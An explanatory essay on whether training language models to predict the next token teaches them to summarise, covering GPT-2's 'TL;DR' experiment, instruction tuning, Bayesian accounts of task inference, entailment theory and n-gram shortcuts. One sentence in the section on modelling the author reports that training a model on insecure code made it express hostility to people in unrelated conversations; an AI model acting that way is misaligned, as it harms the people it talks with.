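# Whether predicting what follows "please summarise this" teaches a language model the task of summarising

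## How a text predictor comes to write summaries

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting it to improve its predictions. They don't have to label the summaries in that collection or explain what a summary is, but if a user pastes in a news article and types "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") or "please summarise this" underneath, the program will often produce a summary.

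Researchers explain this in different ways. The model may have acquired a task model, meaning an internal state or mechanism that represents what makes one text a summary of another, helps produce the output, and works across changes of wording and subject. Or it may have learned only surface patterns, which are regularities of wording, position or format that predict what a summary will look like without representing how it relates to its source. A third view is that the cue, the words that signal that a summary is due, mostly selects a skill the model had already learned in training. Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of how the models work and what sort of text they learn from.

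### Next-token training

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole document is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. For a document of n tokens, the training procedure scores the model's predictions with a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

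The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, and a token given one in a hundred adds 4.6. Next-token training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in whatever direction lowers the loss.

Summaries get no special treatment in this formula. Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *TL;DR*, reprint a comment from the discussion site Reddit about a plumber who sealed a family's cat inside a wall. Its author closed with a summary that begins "plumber opens wall, cat climbs in". A model that gives "cat" a high probability at that point has a lower loss than one that does not. It could get there by tracking who did what in the story. It could also get there because "cat" turns up three times in the paragraph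 above, and words that have occurred recently tend to occur again. The loss is the same either way, which is why Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that the training objective tells us little about how a model meets it. (Some researchers argue that a low enough loss would leave only the first route open.)

### Inside a transformer

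Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it in a way that suits experiments on its internals. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, which starts out as a code for the token there. The list passes through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a feed-forward block. Each of these components reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the list at one layer and position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

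Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and to each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the information from them, and writes the result into the current position's list. The feed-forward block uses only the current position's list.

In this design, every component adds to the same sum, so the final scores are also a sum, with one term for each head and each block. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a particular head directly raised the score of a particular word in a summary. The shared sum also makes it natural to read activations with small classifiers or to copy them from one run into another, as many later experiments do.

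Attention heads also attend only to earlier tokens. When "TL;DR:" follows an article, the activations for the article's own words cannot depend on it, so the model can combine the article with the cue only at the cue or after it. If the request comes before the article instead, the activations throughout the article can carry some trace of it.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token. For a base model, "please summarise this" is evidence about what kind of document the phrase appears in. The document could be an email followed by a reply, but it could as easily be an exercise sheet or a list of writing prompts.

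Jan Leike, who led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, illustrated the difficulty in January 2022 with GPT-3, a base model of 175 billion parameters. According to Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (2022), GPT-3 might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same form, such as one about climate change. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike describes a different failure, in which GPT-3 responds to the same request by explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. He attributes this to the model guessing how a random webpage would continue.

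*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which GPT-3 was given an article about a £140,000 handbag and instructed to summarise it in three sentences. GPT-3 wrote three sentences, one of which wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world, and then added "What is the main idea of the article?" That question makes no sense as a response to a user, but it would be the obvious next line on a reading-comprehension worksheet.

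An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and good responses, and often on human preferences too. The same words work as a request to such a model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, they trained GPT-3 directly on about 13,000 prompts, using good responses that contractors supplied. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained InstructGPT on 31,000 more prompts, using the second model's scores as a reward. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's outputs 85% of the time. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time,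 compared with 41% for GPT-3.

GPT-3 evidently had much of the ability to summarise before any instruction tuning, though a bare request did not bring it out. In Zhang and colleagues' ratings, the full-size GPT-3 scored 3.50 out of 5 for relevance and 2.65 for coherence when asked to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles with no examples. An instruction-tuned model with a five-hundredth of the parameters scored 4.26 and 4.02. Those scores alone might suggest that tuning taught the model to summarise, but when the researchers put five demonstrations (worked pairs of article and summary) in the prompt, GPT-3's scores rose to 4.34 and 3.95 with no change to its parameters. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) likewise suggests that tuning "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training.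 However, a small amount of training might still teach something new.

The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear among newer models. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored small models by how closely their summaries matched those of much larger ones. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71.38 and the instruction-tuned version 71.40, while Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters went from 64.31 to 74.41 after tuning. Xu and colleagues leave the reason open. The term "base" describes how a model was trained and gives little information about the text it was trained on. If that text includes plenty of requests followed by good responses, a base model will predict good responses to requests.

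### Summaries in the training text

Ordinary text is full of summaries, but many of them come before the text they summarise. A headline appears above its article and an abstract above its paper. From these, a model that predicts from left to right gets direct practice at predicting a long text from its summary, which is the reverse of summarising. Such pairs are plentiful, and one standard collection, English Gigaword, holds about 10 million news articles with their headlines.

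Reddit users first wrote "TL;DR" to complain about other people's long posts, but later put it at the end of their own, followed by a short version. This order is useful for training a text predictor because the summary comes after the text. Völske and colleagues searched 286 million Reddit submissions and 1.6 billion comments from 2006 to 2016 for 33 spellings of the phrase. They removed posts by automated accounts and kept those in which the phrase occurred once, with a shorter text after it than before it. This left about 4 million pairs of text and summary, roughly one for every 500 posts. The corpus is called Webis-TLDR-17, and the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, contains 3,848,330 pairs. For submissions, the median length is 269 words for the text and 22 for the summary. A quick look at two general web crawls turned up more than 2 million other pages with the phrase.

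When Völske and colleagues checked 1,000 pairs by hand, they judged 95% correct. Even so, the text after "TL;DR" is sometimes a question or a verdict. One user, for example, describes a coffee kit for travelling and ends by asking which grinder to buy. Nearly 300,000 of the summaries contain offensive words. The text and the summary share a noun phrase in only 966,430 pairs, although that undercounts the real summaries, since a good paraphrase may share none.

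Even the real summaries that Reddit users write after "TL;DR" are not especially good. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports that evaluators preferred newly written human summaries to the Reddit originals 72% of the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and Wu (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that summaries from a model tuned on human preferences also beat the Reddit originals. So a model that perfectly predicted what follows "TL;DR" would produce some fair summaries, along with many careless ones, jokes and questions.

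### The GPT-2 experiment

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reported the first well-known test of whether next-token training yields summarising. In the paper's framing, a system that has learned a single task estimates p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system has to do different things with the same input, so it should estimate p(output | input, task). Earlier designers had often built separate components for separate tasks, but Radford and colleagues noted that ordinary language can specify the task instead. For example, an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version make one sequence of symbols, and a language model can learn to predict the last part from the rest. They speculated that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks that occur in natural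 text, because doing so improves its predictions.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, with activations of 1,600 numbers. Its training text, WebText, came from about 8 million web pages outside Reddit that Reddit users had linked to. The Webis figure therefore measures how common the habit was online, but not how often it appeared in WebText.

To test summarising, the team took news articles from the CNN and Daily Mail dataset, whose reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights the outlets published with their stories. They added "TL;DR:" after each article and had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens, choosing each one from the two most probable. They kept the first three sentences as the summary. For comparison, they also ran the model without the cue.

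They scored the results with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap between a summary and a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Each score balances the share of the reference that appears in the summary against the share of the summary that appears in the reference. The highest possible score is 100.

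| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained system | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| Older trained neural system | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

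The bottom row supports the view that GPT-2 had begun to learn the task. Adding the six-character cue to the end of the prompt raised the score by 6.4 points, although nobody had trained the model to summarise. The row above gives reason for doubt. GPT-2 with the cue scored only 0.4 points higher on average than three sentences picked at random, and it scored lower than they did on pairs of words.

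The 6.4-point difference is also weaker evidence than it looks. Without a cue, the model continues the article, and new material will share fewer words with a summary of the old. Any phrase that prompted the model to restate the article, such as "in other words", might have recovered some of the difference, but the experiment didn't test one. On the other hand, the model's poor score compared with random sentences is partly due to the metric, which measures word overlap with reference summaries. Copying an article's first three sentences requires no comprehension, yet it scores within 1.2 points of the best trained system because journalists put the main points first. Zhang and colleagues later found that human raters scored the CNN and Daily Mail reference summaries below the output of most automatic systems, so overlap with them is a doubtful guide to quality.

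Radford and colleagues observe that GPT-2's outputs resemble summaries but often focus on the last part of the article and get details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. For an article about a Yemeni woman whose family fled its home just before a missile hit, GPT-2 wrote three short sentences about the civil war and the Saudi-led bombing campaign. These would have suited many reports from Yemen at the time, and they didn't mention the family. Radford and colleagues concluded that the model was performing the task in a qualitative sense, but that its performance was "still only rudimentary".

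The shortfall in quality did not last. Zhang and colleagues' raters already judged summaries from the best instruction-tuned GPT-3 to be on par with those by freelance writers. Xu and colleagues found that models of 3 to 4 billion parameters were about as good at summarising news as one of 70 billion. By 2026, language models routinely write sound summaries of news articles.

### Three things a model might represent

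Better summaries do not settle what is going on inside, partly because "the model represents the task" can mean at least three things.

Learning the task can mean that the model represents task identity, which is what task the prompt calls for, as distinct from how to carry it out. The GPT-2 comparison is mainly evidence of this. The model distinguished "a summary comes next" from "the article goes on", and its output changed accordingly. A model could do this and still write a short, confident paragraph with little connection to the text above it.

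The text-summary relation is more demanding. A summary must be shorter than its source, make only claims the source supports, and keep what matters most. A list of typical summary phrases can't supply this last quality, salience, because what matters differs from one article to the next. The summary that put the logo on the wrong garment made a claim its source didn't support, while the one that left out the Yemeni family lacked salience, even if every sentence about the war was true. A model can also have learned the text-summary relation but lack task identity. GPT-3 needed demonstrations to show what it could do with a news article, and often did something else when given only a request.

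The cue for a summary also indicates what kind of author would write it. "TL;DR:" suggests someone on a forum, probably informal and possibly joking, while "Abstract" at the top of a page suggests a researcher. Learning these differences helps a model predict text, since they affect length, tone and care, but it can also make summaries less accurate. If forum users often summarise their own posts badly, the most probable summary of a forum post is a bad one, and a model may produce it even if it can distinguish good summaries from bad. Instruction tuning might then improve summaries largely by changing which kind of author the model imitates, with little effect on what it has learned about how a summary relates to its text.

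## The view that prediction requires a model of the task

The words that follow "please summarise this" depend on whether a summary should come next, which claims the article supports and which parts of it matter. A language model that ignores any of these will predict worse than one that tracks them all. On this view, training that keeps improving the predictions will eventually produce a model of the task.

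Radford and colleagues gave a short argument of this kind alongside their GPT-2 results. A training document might consist of an article, the cue "TL;DR:" and a summary. A developer who wanted only a summariser would train on the loss for the summary's tokens, given everything before them. Next-token training uses the loss for every token in the document, including those in the summary. A model flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss at every token would therefore also reach the lowest loss a summariser could have. For Radford and colleagues, the difficulty was whether training gets that far in practice. In preliminary experiments on a simplified version of the problem, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training. GPT-2 was still improving at prediction when they reported its results.

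Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper and a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated the case with an example in a 2022 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* He asked listeners to imagine the last page of a mystery novel, where the detective is about to name the culprit. He argued that a system that gives the right name a high probability as the next word must have picked up something significant about the plot. He listed summarising among the things people do in text that a good predictor would come to reproduce. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he went further, saying that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led ...". For a summary, that reality would include the article and someone's judgement of what was important in it.

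Sutskever conceded in the 2022 interview that understanding is a nebulous concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a model predicts the next word. The argument therefore needs a more precise account of what good prediction involves.

### Inferring the task from the cue

Probability theory supplies part of that account. Suppose that whatever follows an article belongs to some task t, such as continuing the article, commenting on it or summarising it. The text need not name the task, so the probability of an output y, given an article x and a cue, is a sum over the possible tasks:

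p(y | x, cue) = Σₜ p(y, t | x, cue) = Σₜ p(y | x, cue, t) × p(t | x, cue)

If the cue matters only as evidence about the task, then it makes no further difference once the task is fixed, and the sum becomes:

p(y | x, cue) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) × p(t | x, cue)

This is a mixture, an average of what each task would produce, weighted by how probable each task is. The assumption behind it is only roughly true, since "TL;DR:" and "Abstract" are followed by different sorts of summary, but counting forum and scholarly summaries as separate tasks would fix this.

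The weights come from Bayes' rule, which combines how common each task is (its prior probability) with how often the cue appears when that task comes next:

p(t | x, cue) = p(cue | x, t) × p(t | x) / Σₛ p(cue | x, s) × p(s | x)

Here s runs over the same tasks as t. The invented numbers below show how much a short cue can do.

| What comes next | Prior probability | Probability of "TL;DR:" | Product | Probability after the cue |
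|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article continues | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 0.2% |
| A reader's comment | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 1.8% |
| A summary | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 98% |

Before the cue appears, a summary is the least likely of the three, and the odds favour the article over it by 90 to 1. But the cue is 50,000 times as probable before a summary as in the middle of an article, which easily outweighs those odds. For a base model, a request such as "please summarise this" can be weaker evidence that a summary follows, because it also appears on worksheets like the one GPT-3 seemed to be continuing in the handbag example.

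The formula also separates which task is being done from how a text relates to its summary. The weights, p(t | x, cue), give the probability of each task given the article and the cue. When the task is summarising, p(y | x, t) is the probability of a particular summary given the article.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of mixture to explain in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from demonstrations in the prompt without changing its parameters. One of their example prompts says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In their account, a model trained on long documents has to infer the kind of document, such as a short biography, to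 predict later sentences. They call this hidden variable a concept. At the end of a prompt, the model uses the same inference to identify the concept that the demonstrations share.

A prompt made of demonstrations is an unusual document, though. Biographies rarely go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt contains evidence against the right concept as well as for it. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still infer the right concept if each demonstration adds more information about it than the unusual transitions between demonstrations remove. Under that condition, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, and the model's top prediction becomes the best one available. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly.

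One test of the idea used artificial text with no meaning, generated from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a program that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The training set had 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, and the task was to predict a single token. Models trained on this text became more accurate when given more demonstrations or longer ones. Transformers trained on only one concept or on random sequences did not improve in this way, so the mixture of concepts seemed to matter. The models also failed on concepts that were absent from training.

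One result from Xie and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that better prediction brings better inference about the task. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and an accuracy of 81% on the prompts. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may do well because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model. If so, a network's design affects what it learns about the task, even when two networks predict held-out text about equally well.

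Researchers still dispute whether large language models infer tasks in this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models, treating their outputs as inference over concepts learned in training. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites contrary evidence that language models violate the martingale property. This property requires that, when the order of the data doesn't matter, adding data sampled from a Bayesian learner's own forecast does not change that forecast on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the question as open.

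### How much each kind of knowledge lowers the loss

The mixture shows what an ideal predictor would compute, but training favours a piece of knowledge only to the extent that it lowers the loss. Suppose the article describes a ferry running aground, and the next word of its summary is "ferry". If we measure the loss in bits, using logarithms to base 2, the loss on a word given a probability of one half is one bit.

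A model that predicts only from how common words are in general might give "ferry" a probability of 0.00001, which is a loss of 16.6 bits. If the model has learned that summaries reuse words from their source, it might spread its probability over the article's main vocabulary and give "ferry" 0.05, which reduces the loss by 12.3 bits to 4.3. A model that also represents what the article is about could give "ferry" a higher probability than "harbour", "Tuesday" and the name of the coastguard's spokesman. If it gives "ferry" 0.3, the loss falls by a further 2.6 bits to 1.7.

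These numbers are also invented, but they support a qualified version of the argument. Knowing what matters in the article lowers the loss by about as much as narrowing six equally likely suspects to one in Sutskever's novel. But copying alone achieves more than four-fifths of the total reduction, without any sense of what matters. If training makes large reductions in loss before small ones, the model will learn to recognise what matters late in training.

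The saving from salience is also small when averaged over all the text. If one Reddit post in 500 had a "TL;DR" summary, each summary had two words like "ferry", and posts averaged 290 words, salience would save about 0.00004 bits per word across the whole site. The full saving in training is larger, because knowing what an article is about also helps to predict its later paragraphs, its closing line and its readers' replies. A model could therefore learn much of what it needs for summarising from text that contains no summaries.

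A model has to learn something general, because there are far too many possible articles for it to memorise their summaries. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, estimated how much text it would take to judge from raw sentence counts whether one sentence follows from another, which is a simpler task than summarising. For four-word sentences, it would take about 10 billion training sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21. A news article has hundreds of words, so a model that writes a sensible summary of a new one must be applying some general procedure. This doesn't establish which procedure the model applies, since repeating the names in the opening paragraph would also be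 a general one.

### Learning what follows from a text

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that, under certain assumptions, text alone contains the information a model needs to learn which claims a source supports, even though documents rarely state which sentences follow from which. They studied entailment, where sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

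In their simplest proof, speakers choose at random, with equal probability, among all the sentences they believe. A speaker who has said x believes it, so they could always say it again. After x, y is as likely as a second x only if y is true in every situation where x is. So x entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as the text "x x".

Real people don't talk like this, so the main theorem uses a more realistic speaker, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. These speakers favour sentences that tell the listener something new, and avoid long or complicated ones. The probability that a speaker with beliefs w says y after x is proportional to

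exp(α × I(y | x; w) − c(y))

where I is the new information y gives the listener, c is the cost of saying it, and α sets how much the information counts. Writing $ for the end of the text, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping there. The right side compares saying y a second time with stopping after the first. Repeating y tells the listener nothing, so if y is just as pointless after x, then x must already contain it. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain enough information to tell which sentences follow from which. (A later erratum adds an exception for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.)

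Merrill and colleagues also proved more generally that an ideal model's probabilities determine any relation between the meanings of sentences, as long as a difference in that relation always changes the probability of some text. The proof gives no method for extracting the relation.

The theorem addresses whether the source text supports the claims in a summary, but not whether those claims are the important ones. A list of true but trivial details from the ferry article would pass an entailment test. The theorem also assumes that speakers avoid repetition, whereas people who write summaries repeat things on purpose.

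Merrill and colleagues doubted that the language models of the time would pass the test, because the formula uses p(yy), the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition hardly ever happens in ordinary text, so a model can estimate p(yy) badly with almost no effect on its average loss. The formula distinguished entailed pairs better than chance in their own experiment, but the experiment used a tiny artificial language and a model that predicted each symbol from the two before it.

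Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on 12 real models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of English sentences that people had labelled for entailment, so the evidence is about entailment between short texts, not summarising. They scored each pair by taking the logarithm of both sides of the equation and subtracting one from the other. The score separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance or a comparison based on sentence length. It generally worked better for models that were better at predicting text, as one would expect if the view were right.

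But the score ran in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. In theory, an entailed sentence should be a less likely continuation than one that adds something new. On the main datasets, the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability. Only some special cases, such as sentences built around "and" or "or", matched the original theory.

To find out why, the team took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and question-and-answer pages, and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. They did in 0.24% to 1.88% of cases, depending on the source, whereas the rate would be well under 0.01% if speakers always avoided redundancy. About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one restaurant reviewer complains at length that the oysters were watery and lacked substance, then ends with "Fairly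 disappointed in the oysters."

This gives the case for a task model some support, because it means that ordinary prose contains small summaries with no cue in front of them. A model therefore practises predicting summaries far more often than a count of "TL;DR" posts would suggest. The test itself is weaker evidence. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the score may have reversed because people often explain something in detail and then state the upshot, but they allow that errors in the models' probabilities might have caused the reversal. A simpler possibility is that an entailed sentence shares words with the sentence before it, and a model that favours repeated words rates it as likely for that reason alone. Their comparison controlled for length but not for shared words.

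### Modelling the author

Some researchers hold that a good predictor infers more than the task. It also infers who is writing, their purpose and their circumstances. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare a language model's training text to the view from a camera. Events happen, people write about them, and a data-collection program captures some of the writing. To predict the text that comes next, a strong model would infer what state of the world probably produced the text it already has. A prompt works by changing that inference.

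When "TL;DR:" follows an article, the most likely explanation is that someone has read the article and wants to save others from having to read it. A model that represented this person could infer much of how the summary relates to the article from the person's aims. The summary would be short because its readers are impatient, accurate to the extent that the writer is careful, and focused on what the writer thinks readers want to know.

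Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable model would need to represent some of an author's surroundings as well as the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect the model to represent things close to the author in more detail, since more distant things improve prediction less. They present this as a hypothesis, and one alternative they list is that the model is a loose collection of heuristics.

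Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) have since applied a similar idea to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that next-token training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. They argue that continuing the story requires modelling both characters' beliefs and wishes, as well as the story's implied author. By the same reasoning, an instruction-tuned model asked to "please summarise this" predicts what a helpful, competent assistant would write.

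The evidence that Marks and colleagues collect is mostly about character. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express hostility to people in unrelated conversations. Researchers found that an internal feature driving this kind of change in OpenAI's GPT-4o was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This is good evidence that models represent kinds of speaker and that these representations affect their output, but it doesn't show how a model chooses the contents of a summary.

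The account is also hard to test against a model's failures. When an assistant miscounts the letters in a word, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the limited abilities of the underlying model, which is simulating a competent character badly. The same explanation would cover a summary that invents a fact. It may be correct, but if so, we cannot infer whether a model can carry out the task from how it represents the writer.

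### From ideal predictors to trained models

These arguments are strongest for a predictor that makes no errors, but trained models make errors. Even if a model's average loss is close to the minimum, its remaining errors may fall exactly where the relation between text and summary matters. In the ferry example, a model could copy well without representing which details are important, and its loss would be only 2.6 bits higher on an occasional word.

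Good predictions also do not establish what is happening inside the model. The mixture formula describes the output probabilities, and a model could produce them without computing a separate probability for each task. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can assign almost identical probabilities, or both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero, even though no linear transformation comes close to turning one model's internal representations into the other's. The paper finds the same thing in practice in image classifiers. Two such models might still both represent the task in different forms, but one cannot infer this from their predictions.

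In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever also said that trained models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He added that it is very hard to tell how a model trained on next-token prediction over huge datasets relies on its training text. A mistake might only mean that the text happened to give less support for that case. These remarks are compatible with his mystery novel argument, which concerned a system that is "really, really good" at prediction.

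## The view that surface patterns are enough

A program could write a passable summary of most news articles without any representation of the task, by copying the opening sentences, repeating the most frequent names and imitating the style of other summaries. On this view, next-token training rewards such shortcuts so well that there is little pressure to learn anything deeper, and a good summary is weak evidence that a model has learned more than the shortcuts. A more radical view is that text alone could never teach a model what words mean.

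### Learning from form alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. They write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker might intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A language model's training text contains only the expressions, which Bender and Koller call form. They argue that a model cannot learn the pairing from any amount of form, because half of each pair is missing from the data.

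Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict one islander's replies, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in his place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

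Current language models answer practical questions like this much better than GPT-2 did. That counts against the octopus story as a forecast, but less clearly against the argument, because developers also train many of these models on images and human feedback. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach a model some meaning.

A more direct answer for summarising is that the text-summary relation holds between two pieces of text, and the training data contains plenty of examples of both. Bender and Koller come close to granting this. They suggest that the cue "tl;dr", together with its similarity to phrases like "in summary", "may be enough to bootstrap a successful neural summarizer". They add that one could say such a system reliably finds instances of the relation without understanding the text. But such a system could still have a task model, since a task model need not connect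 either text to the world.

Bender and Koller also warn that a model can score well on a test by using shortcuts. This warning doesn't depend on their theory of meaning. They cite two studies of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. In one, BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the examples so that particular words no longer indicated the answer. In the other, BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by the overlap between them, and scored below chance on examples designed to make that strategy fail. Neither test involved summarising, but overlap would be an easy shortcut there too.

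### How much of prediction n-grams explain

In the invented ferry example, copying alone accounted for most of the drop in loss. Researchers have compared language models with n-gram models to estimate how much of the real models' predictive ability shortcuts could explain. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next word using only counts of which words followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text.

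Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, took more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different stages of training. They tried to predict the probability each snapshot gave to words in ordinary sentences, using only three quantities: how common the word is, its n-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding context. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variation.

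That peak came early in training. The fit then fell, most sharply for the largest models, although after the first few training steps the three quantities always explained at least half of the variation. As the fit declined, the largest models were already overtaking smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the largest models had begun to use more complex cues. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a similar trend with size. The correlation with 5-gram scores was 0.57 for a model of 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one of 2.8 billion.

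More flexible n-gram rules can match a model's top prediction most of the time. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used rules based on up to seven tokens of context, some of which could be ignored or treated as wildcards. The best rule matched the model's top prediction 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. But Nguyen chose the best rule for each prediction from a list of up to 378 after seeing what the model had predicted, and so calls the result a description, not an explanation. The result doesn't show how the model selects one regularity over another, and a representation of the task could well be involved in that selection.

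*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) makes the most literal comparison between a model's predictions and its training text. A model that could represent any function would reach the lowest possible training loss by reproducing the exact counts of what followed each string in that text. Izzo checked how closely Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, approaches those counts. The match was almost perfect for 20% of a sample that deliberately favoured recurring strings, and the best matches were mostly templates and computer code. For strings that had occurred only once or twice, the model often gave almost no probability to the word that came next in the training text. It had not memorised these strings, so its predictions there must have come from something more general.

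Izzo points out that even strings of 20 tokens seldom recur, so an article followed by "TL;DR:" is nearly always a rare string. Nguyen's rules use at most the previous seven tokens, and Michaelov and colleagues tested words within single sentences. These studies can explain why a model that has written "the ferry ran" continues with "aground", but not why its summary is about a ferry.

An experiment by Cheng, Tian and colleagues supports this distinction. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), they built an n-gram table into a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. The table stores lists of numbers for runs of two or three tokens, and the model adds the relevant list to its residual stream when it fits the context. When they switched the table off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension.

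Stored phrases thus seem to matter much less when the answer depends on a passage in the prompt. The test is flawed, because the model had learned to rely on the table and suddenly removing it may disrupt the model in other ways. It also measured reading comprehension rather than summarising. A defender of surface patterns can reply that a summariser's best shortcut is to copy from the article, which needs no stored phrases.

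### Shortcuts on news articles

Copying the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article produces a summary that is hard to beat, and it scored 17.7 on ROUGE-2 in the GPT-2 comparison. *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* (2019) reports the same score for a language model of 135 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia and then on all 287,227 training articles and their summaries. By this measure, training on all those examples gave the model no advantage over copying the first three sentences.

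A summariser could also repeat the article's most frequent names. Three random sentences, which tend to mention the main people and places, give a rough idea of how well this would score. They scored about half as much as the opening. Names alone would probably score less, because a list of names contains few of the word pairs in a summary.

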